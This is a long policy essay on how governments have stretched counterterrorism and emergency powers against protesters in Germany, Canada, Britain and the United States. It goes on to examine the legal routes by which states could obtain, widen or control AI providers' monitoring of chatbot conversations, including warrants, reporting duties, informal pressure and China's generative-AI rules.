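Islamist attackers struck twice in Bavaria in July 2016, on a train near Würzburg and outside a music festival in Ansbach. That December a man the German authorities already considered dangerous drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. In 2017 Bavaria's parliament responded by raising the maximum preventive detention a judge could approve from two weeks to three months, with no fixed limit on renewals. After much criticism, the parliament cut the maximum in 2021 to one month, which a judge could extend to two.

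Although the government had talked about terrorists, the law didn't mention them. Police could detain someone if detention was indispensable to preventing an imminent crime or an administrative offence of considerable importance to the public. Blocking traffic can amount to the crime of coercion in Germany. In November 2022 members of Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"), a climate group, glued themselves to a road in central Munich twice in one day, and judges ordered about a dozen of them held for up to 30 days.

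Officials had some reason to worry about the blockades. That same week, a blockade in Berlin had delayed a rescue vehicle on its way to a cyclist trapped under a truck. The cyclist later died, though the emergency doctor concluded that the delay had not affected her treatment.

The Munich detentions were a different kind of error from those in the studies of psychiatric patients. The activists had announced that they would block roads again, so the prediction was probably right. The error was holding people for a month, without a conviction, to prevent a traffic jam. Authorities who can rarely identify terrorists in advance can still be very good at identifying protesters, because protesters publish their plans, and this makes it tempting to reuse counterterrorism powers on protest. In June 2023 Bavaria's constitutional court upheld the detention rules and left it to judges to keep each detention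 proportionate, although judges had approved the Munich detentions.

### Frozen accounts in Canada

In January and February 2022, truckers and others opposed to Covid-19 rules occupied the streets around Canada's parliament, while other groups blocked border crossings. At Coutts, in Alberta, police seized guns, ammunition and body armour and charged four men with conspiring to murder officers. On February 14, the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time.

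That law borrows its definition of a security threat from the law governing Canada's intelligence service, though it isn't a counterterrorism statute. The relevant part of the definition covers serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological objective. The government also extended its rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to crowdfunding sites. Even without a court order, banks had to stop serving anybody involved "directly or indirectly" in the prohibited assemblies, and nobody could sue them for it if they acted in good faith.

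Banks froze about 280 accounts holding about C$8 million. The police said they had given the banks the names of organisers and truck owners, but never a list of donors. Account holders had no formal way to contest the freeze, which also cut off spouses who shared an account. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

A public inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. The inquiry, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that it had not, and that the freezes were an unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. As for the alleged murder plot, a jury acquitted two of the men of conspiracy in 2024 but convicted them of weapons offences and mischief. The other two had pleaded guilty to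 lesser charges.

The short duration is a point in the government's favour, and some of the credit belongs to the Emergencies Act, which requires parliamentary approval and an inquiry afterwards. But two months later the government made the reporting rules for crowdfunding permanent. It had decent reasons, since terrorists and fraudsters also raise money online, but the rules had been introduced to deal with one protest.

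### The ban on Palestine Action

On July 5, 2025, the British government added Palestine Action, a group that damages property to disrupt the arms trade with Israel, to its official list of banned terrorist organisations. This step, called proscription, meant that holding a sign supporting the group, which had been legal, could now be a terrorism offence.

Two weeks before the ban, members of Palestine Action broke into a Royal Air Force base and damaged two aircraft. In a 2024 raid on a site belonging to the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems, an activist with a sledgehammer fractured a police sergeant's spine. British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if its aim is to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause, so the ban did not require an intent to kill. Officials judged that three of the group's 385 actions over five years met this definition,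 according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Jewish organisations supporting the ban told the court that activists had also attacked Jewish charities and businesses. Other Jewish organisations rejected the claim that the group had targeted Jews.

The police could already arrest people for burglary, assault and criminal damage. *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (Keenan and Smith, 2026) explains that the Home Secretary wanted to ban Palestine Action partly because a ban gave police an "additional lever" to disrupt the group. The law allowed her to ban it but did not require her to, and she had a published policy on what to consider. The High Court ruled in February 2026 that this policy did not allow her to consider convenience for the police, since that reason would justify banning any group that met the definition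 of terrorism. It also found that the ban interfered too much with freedom of expression and assembly.

Five appeal judges reversed both findings in June, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) describes. The National's *Ban on violent Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the group's secrecy, its use of violence in some cases, and training manuals that showed an intention to promote more violence. PILA's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Proscription of Palestine Action* (2026) adds that the court gave heavy weight to future risks to people and property, though it accepted that many of the group's supporters were otherwise law-abiding. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal on November 4 and 5, 2026, and reserved its judgment.

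*UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) reports more than 3,600 arrests under the Palestine Action ban by June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 11, 2001, and more than 4,000 by November. Most were for holding placards, according to *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (AEJ UK, 2026). More than 700 people faced charges that carry up to six months in prison. Many had held the signs in order to get arrested and overload the system, so the total partly reflects the campaign's determination. The government's lawyer pointed out that people may still support Palestine and oppose Israel as long as they do not back this group (Associated Press, *London police make arrests outside court hearing Palestine Action ban appeal*, 2026). Even so, a few serious attacks led to the arrest of thousands of people who had not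 attacked anyone.

After the High Court's ruling, the ban remained in force during the appeal, but its enforcement changed. The Metropolitan Police announced that they would stop arresting people simply for showing support, according to a report carried by Newswav. By June they were again making arrests outside the court.

### NSPM-7 and the American crackdown on "antifa"

In September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-7. The memorandum, published by the White House as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites Kirk's murder, the killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas. These were serious crimes, and it would be legitimate for a government to investigate whether anyone had organised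 them.

The memorandum lists "common threads" that supposedly connect such violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. It tells the Attorney General to identify further "indicia" to guide investigators. Its examples of politically motivated terrorist acts include trespass and civil disorder, although the federal definition of domestic terrorism covers only acts dangerous to human life. It also tells the Treasury to give banks guidance on reporting suspicious payments.

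EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* argues that no law lets the administration designate a domestic group as terrorist, and that antifa, short for "anti-fascist", isn't an organisation. Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the campaign group Free Press, agree that the memorandum creates no new powers. Its effect comes from directing agencies' existing powers at particular targets. According to Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*, the FBI's centre for this work has 13 staff from the tax authority. The outlet also reports that federal agents in Minneapolis cited the memorandum when they used undercover officers and financial investigations to monitor unions and churches that opposed an immigration operation. The Justice Department has denied infringing on free speech. Jindia and Benavidez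 write that the government has also listed opponents of data centres as "anti-technology extremists".

The best-known prosecution followed a shooting on July 4, 2025, before the memorandum existed. A protester, Benjamin Song, shot a police officer outside the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas. The officer survived. In June 2026 Song was sentenced to 100 years for attempted murder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026), which calls the event a planned attack by an "Antifa cell". Seven other people received 50 or 70 years that day or soon after, for crimes that included riot, using explosives and supporting terrorists. Osibamowo (2026), in *Ninth Prairieland defendant sentenced to 50 years in prison*, reports that six people who pleaded guilty received two to 15 years.

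Song was the only defendant accused of shooting the officer. *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* (Sledge, 2026) reports that prosecutors used the defendants' black clothes and their use of Signal as evidence for the charge of supporting terrorism. A jury convicted Daniel Sanchez Estrada, who was not at the protest, of concealing evidence because he moved a box of anti-fascist pamphlets to hide it from investigators. He was sentenced to 30 years, far longer than normal for that crime, because of the terrorism label.

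The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. People whom the government prosecutes or searches can still use their ordinary rights, but a union that only suspects surveillance has little to challenge. Trump issued the memorandum without asking Congress, and a later president could withdraw it the same way. The approach may spread to other countries in the meantime, since more than 65 governments discussed left-wing terrorism at a meeting in Washington in July 2026, according to an article by the political scientist Melinda Haas, republished by Techdirt.

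### What a ban on "terrorism" would have caught

OpenAI's rules forbid using its models for terrorism, as most people would want. The reach of such a ban depends on how the state's power over protest expands. Officials may apply a vague category to new people, as London's police did with "expedient". A minister may add a name to a list, which immediately changes who counts as a terrorist. Or police and prosecutors may enforce the law against different people without changing it.

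The table shows how an ordinary ban on helping or promoting terrorism might apply to requests that protesters in each case could have typed. The answers are judgements, since no provider has published how it would treat such requests.

| Case | Possible request | Would the ban catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2003 | A leaflet against the arms fair | No, unless reviewers treated any protest near a sensitive site as suspicious |
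| Munich, 2022 | Advice on gluing a hand to a road | Probably not, but a ban on "illicit activity" would |
| Ottawa, 2022 | A fundraising page for the truckers | No, though a ban on illegal activity might during the nine days of emergency |
| Britain, 2025 | A placard supporting Palestine Action | Yes, from July 5, if the provider follows the British list |
| United States, 2025 onwards | An essay against capitalism and border controls | No, unless the provider adopts the memorandum's indicators |

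Political decisions enter a provider's rules most directly through official lists. If a company uses government lists to define terrorist groups, its monitoring widens whenever a government adds a group, even if the company's own rules stay the same. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, observes that Britain's terrorism law was already broad and that ministers' powers under it are now broad too. A provider that used the British list would be relying on both. If it applied that list worldwide, it would also block people in countries where supporting a listed group is legal.

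Ignoring official lists of banned groups also has drawbacks. The lists are often right, and a provider that made its own would have to judge armed groups in dozens of countries, probably with less information than governments have. A reasonable compromise is to apply the lists to requests that would help a group attack people or raise money, but not to praise, criticism or placards. A provider operating in Britain might still have to follow British law on support for banned groups, but it could limit that rule to Britain.

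Vague categories are a problem even if no government gets involved. A classifier for "extremism" might learn the same signs that NSPM-7 lists, because people who commit political violence often write about capitalism, migration or religion. Millions of other people write about these subjects too, so the provider could end up flagging an ideology without intending to.

Changes in enforcement are the hardest for outsiders to detect. In London, anyone could count the arrests outside the court, but a provider's reviewers could become quicker to escalate messages about one movement than another, with no public event to reveal it.

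### Powers that stayed closer to their purpose

These five cases were chosen because governments used exceptional powers against protesters, so they can't show how often this happens. Nobody seems to have counted the powers that were used only for their original purpose, and those rarely make the news. Controls on dangerous materials are the most likely examples.

The United States keeps a list of several dozen "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose the greatest danger to the public or to farming. Laboratories that hold them must register, and their staff need an FBI security check. The checks are intrusive, but they apply to people who have chosen to work with agents such as anthrax or Ebola, and an inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed agent. International nuclear inspectors likewise measure plutonium and enriched uranium by weight. These controls are hard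 to use against protesters because protests hardly ever involve such materials.

Even so, fear of biological weapons led to the prosecution of Steve Kurtz, an artist who made work about biotechnology. In 2004 he called an ambulance when his wife died of heart failure in their home in Buffalo, New York. Police noticed his laboratory equipment, and federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, and a grand jury did not charge him with any weapons offence. Prosecutors instead charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained $256 worth of bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. The narrow weapons law had protected him from a terrorism charge, but prosecutors could still use the fraud laws, which cover far more conduct.

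Chemical weapons law has a similar weakness. The treaty's schedules name specific substances, but its general definition covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose. This stops an attacker from escaping the law by using a new poison. It also allowed American prosecutors to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out Bond's conviction under the chemical weapons statute, ruling that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover an ordinary local assault.

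A classifier limited to detailed help with scheduled chemicals or select agents would be narrow for much the same reasons as existing controls on those materials. Its subject is technical, experts can test its decisions, and very few political activists would have any reason to ask for such help. It would also miss new agents that are not yet on a list, which matters if AI makes them easier to design. A provider could cover those by naming the dangerous step, such as making a virus more transmissible, without referring to the politics of the person asking. But a classifier has to scan everyone's messages, whereas a laboratory inspector sees only registered laboratories, and the provider can change its list without a legislature's approval.

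## By what routes a state could take over a provider's monitoring

AI providers already scan chatbot conversations and store many of them, so a government can learn what its critics type without building its own surveillance system. Officials can demand the conversations, ask for them in an emergency, or order providers to search, keep records, or report what they find. They can also pressure a company informally or take control of it. American law blocks some of these routes much better than others.

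### Demands for stored conversations

The legal document American police need depends on the kind of data they want. OpenAI gives them a user's name, email address and payment details in response to a subpoena, which an agency can often issue without a judge. The company requires a search warrant or an equivalent order for prompts and answers. To get a warrant, police must describe what they want to search and show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

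The warrant rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts have not always applied it to information people give to companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional right to privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", anyone who shares information with a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on. If courts applied the doctrine strictly, chatbot users would have no constitutional protection.

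Courts have since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails held by a provider, so the government needs a warrant to read them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended similar protection to a week of phone location records, partly because they reveal so much and partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

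In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court went further, ruling that obtaining even two hours of someone's location history is a search. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google provide data about every phone within 150 metres of the bank. The Court reasoned that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

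That reasoning fits a chatbot conversation well, but the case was about location. Best Lawyers argues that *Warshak* is the closer precedent, because the user writes a prompt and entrusts it to a provider, as with an email. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), published shortly before *Chatrie*, found no federal decision on whether chat histories are protected.

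At least one judge has reasoned the other way in a civil case. In January 2026 Sidney Stein ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times, which is suing it, 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. According to Common Dreams, he considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls are wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. His order doesn't let police obtain conversations without a warrant, but a prosecutor could use the same argument.

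The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also gives users some protection by limiting what online services may disclose to the government. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that prompts and answers count as "contents" under the Act and that police therefore need a warrant to obtain them. But *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) points out that the Act still lets the government obtain some content without one. For now, much depends on company policy. OpenAI requires a warrant for content, while xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas.

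#### Searching for whoever typed something

In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator mentioned that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and he shared the answer. The warrant required OpenAI to identify the account behind that exchange, and OpenAI sent investigators a spreadsheet.

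This was a reasonable use of the power, since the text was unique and the agents had good evidence against the person who wrote it. But Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, worries about what she calls "reverse prompt warrants", which police use to find out who typed particular words. A warrant for everyone who had searched for the address of a burned house might identify the arsonist, but it would also identify innocent people, such as party guests and a pizza courier.

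Google's experience suggests how quickly such a technique could spread. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. *Chatrie* left open whether the Virginia warrant was valid, so it's unclear how broad a reverse warrant may be. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that officers had at first wanted more data on all 19 phones in the area and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

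OpenAI says a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which would rule out many reverse warrants. If a judge signed one anyway, OpenAI could challenge it in court but could not ignore it.

#### How often governments ask

Government requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in a year and a half:

| Period | Account data | Conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
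| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over conversations in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. The table excludes secret national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 of these for the same six months. Anthropic received two requests for conversations in that period, covering eight accounts.

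Governments asked OpenAI for conversations 146 times in six months, or about 73 times a quarter, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals of its own in the third quarter of 2026. The company may therefore be reporting more people to the police than the police are asking about.

Chats can sometimes be obtained even after users delete them. At an agency's request, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked, while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal process. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that such requests, which don't need a judge's approval, could force a company to copy a journalist's private data. A court can also stop deletion for everybody. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, a judge made the company keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have erased. That obligation ended on September 26, 2025.

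Users can't challenge a demand for their data if they don't know about it. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids notice, but courts can forbid it indefinitely. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Justice Department obtained data from Apple about two Democratic members of Congress in 2018, and gag orders kept this secret until 2021.

### Emergency disclosure

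The Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from volunteering a user's conversations to the government, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. An officer who convinces the provider that such an emergency exists can get the conversations and the user's identity without going to a judge.

OpenAI requires the officer to explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would prevent the harm. It seems to take this requirement seriously, since it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. But 28 requests arrived in the following six months, and OpenAI has not published how many it granted. After a tragedy like Tumbler Ridge, an employee with an hour to decide may be much more afraid of wrongly refusing than of wrongly agreeing.

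Someone can also get user data from a provider by inventing an emergency. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. A dishonest official could do this more easily because they could send the request from a real government email address.

### A duty to report what a provider finds

The model for such a duty is 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, which requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches files to known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material (Anthropic, 2026).

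The state can use these reports because of the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company may look through its users' messages. As Inside Privacy explains, police may then repeat the company's search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing the company had not already learned. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which delivery staff opened a damaged parcel and found cocaine.

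Automated scanning makes this harder to apply. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, Google reported them, and a police officer looked at them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that he had gone beyond Google's search because no one at Google had viewed the files, but other appeals courts disagree.

Human review protects chatbot users from a classifier's mistakes, but once a reviewer has read a conversation and sent it to the police, the police probably don't need a warrant to read the same text. If a provider forwarded a classifier's flag without human review, at least some courts would require the police to get a warrant before reading the conversation, but far more of the people reported would be harmless.

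#### Reporting versus searching

The Fourth Amendment applies when a company searches on the government's behalf. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022) shows how close a private search can come to a government search. Yahoo investigated a network selling child abuse material from the Philippines, reported what it found and met the FBI several times. Later an FBI agent sent Facebook a subpoena for basic account data and marked it "child safety". This automatically triggered a review of Rosenow's private messages, which Facebook then reported. The agent had not known this would happen, but she acknowledged that she would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain the information.

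The court ruled that both companies had acted for their own reasons, such as keeping child abusers off their services. The law required them to report what they found, but it did not require them to search. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) quotes the court as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Judge Susan Graber dissented because the government had known of Yahoo's searches and accepted them, and because Yahoo's motives were closely tied to law enforcement.

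Few people will regret the result, because Rosenow had filmed himself abusing children, but the same reasoning could let an agency benefit from a chatbot provider's review of somebody's private chats. If the provider automatically reread an account whenever a subpoena mentioned "threats of violence", an officer could trigger a review by putting that phrase in the subpoena.

The distinction between reporting and searching also wouldn't stop Congress from adding subjects to the list. In 2015 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed a bill, modelled on the child abuse law, that would have made technology companies report "terrorist activity" they became aware of, but it didn't pass. Courts might well accept such a duty under the Fourth Amendment. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would be a bigger obstacle, because a conversation about political violence is usually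 lawful, unlike possessing child abuse images.

### A duty to search or keep records

If Congress ordered AI providers to scan every conversation, the scanning would probably count as a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. But the Court upheld the tests as reasonable, even without warrants, because of the danger to the public. A government could use the same argument to defend mandatory scanning for biological weapons, and it would be a fairly good argument for that narrow purpose, though a poor one for scanning for "extremism".

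Requiring providers to keep records is easier to defend in court. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities and transactions and report some transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld these requirements in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). As de Mello Barreto explains, the Court relied partly on the fact that the Act gave the government no direct access to the stored records, so officials still needed legal process to get them.

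Two years later, in *Miller*, the Court decided that this process could be a mere subpoena and that the customer had no constitutional right to object. The bank had kept the cheques in that case because of the Bank Secrecy Act. The limit that had helped make the record-keeping acceptable was therefore much weaker than it had looked. *Warshak* and *Chatrie* make the same result less likely for conversations, though they don't rule it out.

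The banking rules also grew without much new legislation. The government set the reporting threshold for cash at $10,000 in the early 1970s and never raised it for inflation, so it now covers transactions worth about an eighth as much in real terms. In 2023, banks filed roughly 20 million reports on large cash transactions and 4.6 million on suspicious activity. Financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs, though far less directly than chatbot conversations can. Justice Lewis Powell had cited what transactions can reveal when he warned in *Shultz* that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

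De Mello Barreto still considers the banking model useful for AI, provided that lawmakers limit it to catastrophic misuse and add stronger safeguards. His best argument is that if companies must report misuse but not search for it, they have a reason to stop looking, because they only have to report what they find. A duty to search would remove that incentive, but companies could no longer reject a kind of monitoring because its benefits don't justify the harm to users.

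A law can require providers to search users' conversations without explicitly saying so. According to an article carried by Epoch Times, Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbots to interrupt anyone who expresses an intention to kill, which a provider can hardly do without scanning conversations for such statements.

The main frontier AI bills in the US Congress concern models and their developers, rather than users' conversations. They provide for evaluations and powers to block dangerous releases. One draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models. Because these evaluators would work close to the systems that hold user data, the bill should state whether they may look at that data.

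### Informal pressure

An official can also ask a provider, in private and without a statute or a judge, to hand over conversations or block a subject. The Stored Communications Act makes it risky for a provider to hand over conversations voluntarily, but it doesn't limit what a provider may block or whom it may ban. Informal pressure is therefore better suited to changing the list of forbidden subjects than to obtaining logs.

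Apple's removal of ICEBlock shows how quickly a government demand can work. The app let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi's Justice Department demanded that Apple remove it from the App Store, and Apple did so the same day. Officials argued that the app endangered agents, and they had some reason for concern: a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the week before. The developer compared the app to those that warn drivers about police on the road, and later sued. Google also removed similar apps, citing its own policies.

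In June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Officials may have had good safety reasons, and no user data was involved. But the episode shows that a major provider will change its plans without being forced to.

#### Subpoenas for critics

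The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has tried to identify people who criticise or film its officers. It often uses administrative subpoenas, which it issues itself. If a company refuses to comply, the department has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, so these subpoenas work partly by intimidation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has compiled a list of these demands since early 2025. One concerned a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a federal prosecutor. Another sought data on ten YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a church in Minnesota, and Google objected. The department withdrew many of its demands after users went to court or companies asked questions, but replaced two of them with grand jury subpoenas. Companies handed over data in at least three cases: Google on a student who had attended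 a pro-Palestinian protest, PayPal on a racial justice group, and T-Mobile on a journalist and others.

The list probably makes resistance look more successful than it is, because outsiders mostly learn of a subpoena when somebody fights it. The demands sought names and account details rather than messages. A name can be enough for repression, since the government has usually already read the offending post. A chatbot user is somewhat safer in this respect. Officials can't see a private chat, so they have no account to ask about until somebody reports the chat, they find it on a phone or they obtain a reverse warrant.

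#### What the courts allow

The First Amendment limits this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and whether their persuasion amounts to coercion depends on factors such as how much power they have over the company.

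*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it is to get a court to rule on government pressure. Two states and several social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the users had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

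A chatbot user would usually find this even harder to prove. The author of a removed post can at least point to its removal. If a provider widened a classifier after a phone call from a ministry, users would see only a few more refusals, with no way to know whether the cause was an official, a new policy or a bug. Bondi made the pressure easier for ICEBlock's developer to prove by publicly announcing what she had done, but an official who wanted to avoid a lawsuit could keep quiet.

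### Direct control, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A state that controlled the provider could read users' messages, identify them, change the classifier and report them directly to the police. It could gain control by owning the company, by passing a law that lets it give the company orders, or by using emergency powers. In the United States, a president would struggle to do this alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. But a government can also punish a company until it agrees to the government's terms.

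In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They then got into a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in February 2026 that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

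The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should decide, since most people would not want arms companies choosing which lawful military operations to allow. But limiting the military to lawful uses protects people only from what the law prohibits. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups argued in a court brief that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). Parnell could therefore have been sincere in calling mass surveillance illegal while the department kept the right to do much of what Amodei feared.

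When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the department's use of Claude and that of its contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the judge saw it as punishment for the company's public criticism of the government's position.

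On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds to regard Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

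The dispute was about analysing data that the government already had or could buy, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for Claude users' conversations. It matters here because a provider that turned down an informal request for a new classifier category could now expect that a government might label it a security risk, and that at least one appeals court might let the label stand. Refusing can also benefit a provider. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon.

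### China's rules, where political speech is misuse

China has combined most of these routes in one set of rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. One article forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids terrorism, violence and obscenity, so a provider has to treat a call for political reform as misuse under the same rule as a call for a bombing.

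Under the Measures, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must warn them or restrict or end their service, and must also keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. The Measures also forbid providers from unlawfully keeping identifiable records or unlawfully giving them to others. This may protect people from advertisers and thieves, but it doesn't protect them from the state, because the law requires providers to report to the authorities.

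TC260-003, a technical standard published in February 2024, sets out what providers should do in practice. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and test the model on at least 500 questions it ought to refuse. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Providers should also use keywords or classifiers to check what users type, and suspend anyone who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

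China's system closely resembles Anthropic's, with a written list, a classifier, a threshold and a graded response. China's standard also limits false alarms by allowing a model to refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of at least 500 questions, on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and culture. A state that censors chatbots still wants people to use them, and apparently prefers that users get the approved answer instead of a refusal.

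The main differences are who writes the list and what happens after a match. Chinese rules also tie accounts to real identities, usually through a phone number, and require network operators to keep logs for at least six months. There seems to be no public count of chatbot users the companies have reported, so it's unclear whether they report people often or mainly block them.

### A lawful protest, traced through each route

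Suppose a student in Chicago uses a chatbot to organise a peaceful march against immigration raids. She asks it to plan a route past a federal building, write a leaflet and explain what marchers should do if the police arrest them. She has broken no law and probably none of the main American providers' terms of service.

A demand for a protester's chatbot conversations should fail before the march, because there is no crime for which a judge could find probable cause. If somebody breaks a window during the march, police could seek a reverse warrant for the accounts of everyone who asked the chatbot about that street that day, including the protester, shopkeepers and bus passengers. Police could then read her chats even if she was not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked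 officers, although nobody suspected the newspaper of a crime.

To make an emergency request, the police would need to show that somebody's life was in danger, and a march alone wouldn't qualify. But if an anonymous caller had threatened to shoot officers at the march, the provider might release the organiser's conversations to help find the caller, and the police would then also have her list of volunteers.

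The existing duty to report wouldn't affect her, because it covers only child abuse. If Congress extended it to domestic terrorism and defined that narrowly, the provider would still have nothing to report. But if the definition followed the indicators in President Trump's 2025 memorandum, a cautious company might report a leaflet that was hostile to immigration enforcement.

Banks must keep many of their records for five years. If chatbot providers had to do the same, the duty would not harm the organisers of a march on the day, but a government elected afterwards could search the records for them without having watched them at the time. It would still need a warrant, assuming courts extend *Warshak* to chatbots.

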